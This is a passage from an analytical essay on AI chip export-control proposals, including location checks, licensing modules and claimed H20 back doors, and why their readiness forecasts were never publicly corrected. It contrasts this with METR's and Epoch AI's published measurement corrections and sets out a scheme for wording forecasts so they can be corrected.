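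Nvidia recommended "independent validation" as good practice but cited no independent examination of the H20. An examination could have found a back door or given some evidence that there was none, but it could not have provided the proof that the *People's Daily* wanted because, as Cankaya points out, there is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden weakness. On 10 August a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster was still calling the H20 unsafe, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025).

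### The missing clarification

No author or institute appears to have publicly explained, in response to the regulator, which features existed and which were only proposals. The closest clarification is a fact sheet from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, written in response to Nvidia's post rather than the regulator's statement. The Action Fund agrees with Nvidia that chips should have no back doors or kill switches and claims that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms".

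The passage the fact sheet quotes from the bill is weaker. It bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so the bill does not require a kill switch, but a manufacturer could still add one. The fact sheet therefore corrects one misunderstanding and introduces a smaller one. It also concerns what a law would require of future exports, while the regulator was asking about chips already on sale.

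The silence is understandable, since the regulator had named nobody. No institute had to reply, and one that did might have seemed to be admitting that it was the source. CNAS had already written in December 2024, in the appendix of the later paper, that its licensing proposal did not imply "an at-will remote shutdown capability". But somebody who had found the January 2024 report would not see that sentence. In November 2025 the web page for the January report had no note about the matter.

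A short note would have been enough to explain that the report proposed a licensing module, that its authors knew of no Nvidia data-centre chip with one, and that location checks using existing functions were a separate idea. Nvidia could have quoted this to the regulator as evidence from people who favoured such mechanisms and had no commercial reason to deny that the mechanisms existed.

### Looking for corrections to the proposals

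A comparison of the proposals' successive texts, and of the CNAS and RAND publication pages, found no formal correction of a readiness claim. RAND's page mentions no revision, and the next FlexHEG report did not revisit the forecast for the end of 2025. IAPS's old cost figure stayed in use after the estimate rose. CSET's cost finding dates only from September 2026, so a missing correction there would mean little.

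CNAS presented its changed view in a new paper in December 2024. The paper says it "summarizes this previous work" but does not mention that it drops the 18-month estimate and weakens the claim about existing functions. A reader who trusted the word "summarizes" would have no reason to check the older report for differences.

Publishers can also change a paper's label without notice, but CNAS did not add the label "A Working Paper" to its December paper later in response to criticism. Its announcement on the day of release already used that label in the title.

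The December paper ends with a statement of institutional standards covering intellectual independence, lobbying and donor disclosure. The statement makes authors solely responsible for the views in CNAS publications. It includes no procedure for reporting or handling errors, though CNAS may have a separate rule for this. Making authors responsible is reasonable for opinions but awkward for corrections, because an author who has moved on may be unable to edit the page. Fist, for example, had a post at another think tank by the time the paper came out.

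Several of the main hardware papers are preprints. Servers such as arXiv keep each dated version, so anyone can see that a text changed. Many new versions only fix typos or add references. Authors can add a comment on what they changed, but if they don't, readers have to compare the versions themselves.

The absence of public corrections does not show that the proposals were free of errors. Nobody built most of the mechanisms, so there were few opportunities to test the estimates in practice. Authors may also have told congressional staff privately that a figure was out of date, or changed a web page between two archived copies. A correction policy written for factual mistakes might not cover a judgement that was reasonable at the time but became wrong later.

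### Two measurements that their publishers corrected

Corrections from groups that measure AI systems are much easier to find. METR, a research organisation, estimates an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person takes. METR's January 2026 table listed 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

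In March 2026 METR published a fix that lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and it discussed the subject in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. If the full 20% applied to Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon would fall from 320 to 256 minutes.

Readers can also work out how much the correction matters from METR's January estimate that time horizons were doubling every 89 days. At that rate, the largest correction, a 20% cut, would undo log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, of a doubling and put a model about 29 days further back on the trend than METR had first reported. The error is noticeable but does not change the general picture of rapid growth.

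In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Its hardest tier had 43 problems, down from 50 when Epoch launched that tier in July 2025.

The 42% is the share of problems with errors and doesn't measure how far any model's score moved. Readers can still see from the version number that old and new scores aren't directly comparable. If a model had solved 20 problems that remained in the hardest tier, its score would rise from 40% to 47% even though the model hadn't improved.

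Errors in 42% of a benchmark's problems are embarrassing, and changing a headline number by a fifth is not trivial. But both groups said how large the error was, and readers could tell the old results from the new ones. The corrections don't prove that the remaining figures are right, but they give later users a reason to check which version they are citing.

### Making a forecast correctable

METR and Epoch could correct their results because each had something definite to check them against. An analyst can repeat a calculation, and a mathematician can check an answer. Simple factual errors are just as easy to fix, such as Geopolitechs dating the Chip Security Act to March 2025 instead of May.

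The claim "feasible within two years" has no such comparison. If nobody builds the mechanism, its supporters can say that it was feasible but nobody funded it, and if somebody builds a version that a smuggler can fool, they can say they meant a version for cooperative customers. The forecast may also have been sensible even if it fails, just as a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is not necessarily wrong when the day is dry. So authors can change their minds without ever having to publish a correction.

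Better wording would separate the function from its security and say what counts as success. A group that proposed location checks might write:

- By 31 December 2028, software on unmodified H100 servers will place at least 950 of 1,000 cooperating chips in the correct country. Probability: 80%.
- By the same date, a team with $500,000, six months and physical access will have tried and failed to fake the location of ten chips. Probability: 30%.
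- If nobody has funded these tests by the end of 2027, we will withdraw both forecasts and explain why on this page.

The numbers are only examples, but each specifies something that "feasible" leaves open. The second forecast specifies the attacker's budget and access, so a successful demonstration with friendly customers could not confirm it. The third line addresses the excuse that nobody did the work by requiring a public notice on a known date if that happens, whereas CNAS's 18-month estimate could remain on a web page indefinitely.

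Probabilities also let authors correct a forecast before its deadline. Suppose that in 2027 researchers published a cheap way to copy an H100's private key. The group could lower the second probability from 30% to 5% that week and name the attack as the reason. Its readers, like METR's, would then have the old value, the new value and an explanation.

It takes a series of results to show whether a forecaster's probabilities were right. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. If a group made ten independent forecasts at 70% and only two came true, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because accurate 70% forecasts would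 do that poorly or worse only about once in 600 such sets. Few policy groups publish enough forecasts about hardware for a test like this, so they would have to pool results across several proposals.

Precise wording may lead authors to choose easy targets to protect their record, or to avoid forecasts about security because the tests are expensive. A funder could reduce the second problem by paying for the test when it pays for the proposal, and by choosing testers who have no stake in the result.

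Forecasts also need to come with a dated description of the present, such as "As of January 2024, we know of no Nvidia data-centre chip that stops working when a licence expires." Nvidia or an independent engineer could dispute that statement, and its authors could update it when a new chip came out. In July 2025, reporters could have used it to answer the claim about remote shutdown directly, although a government looking for reasons to favour domestic chips could still have ignored it.
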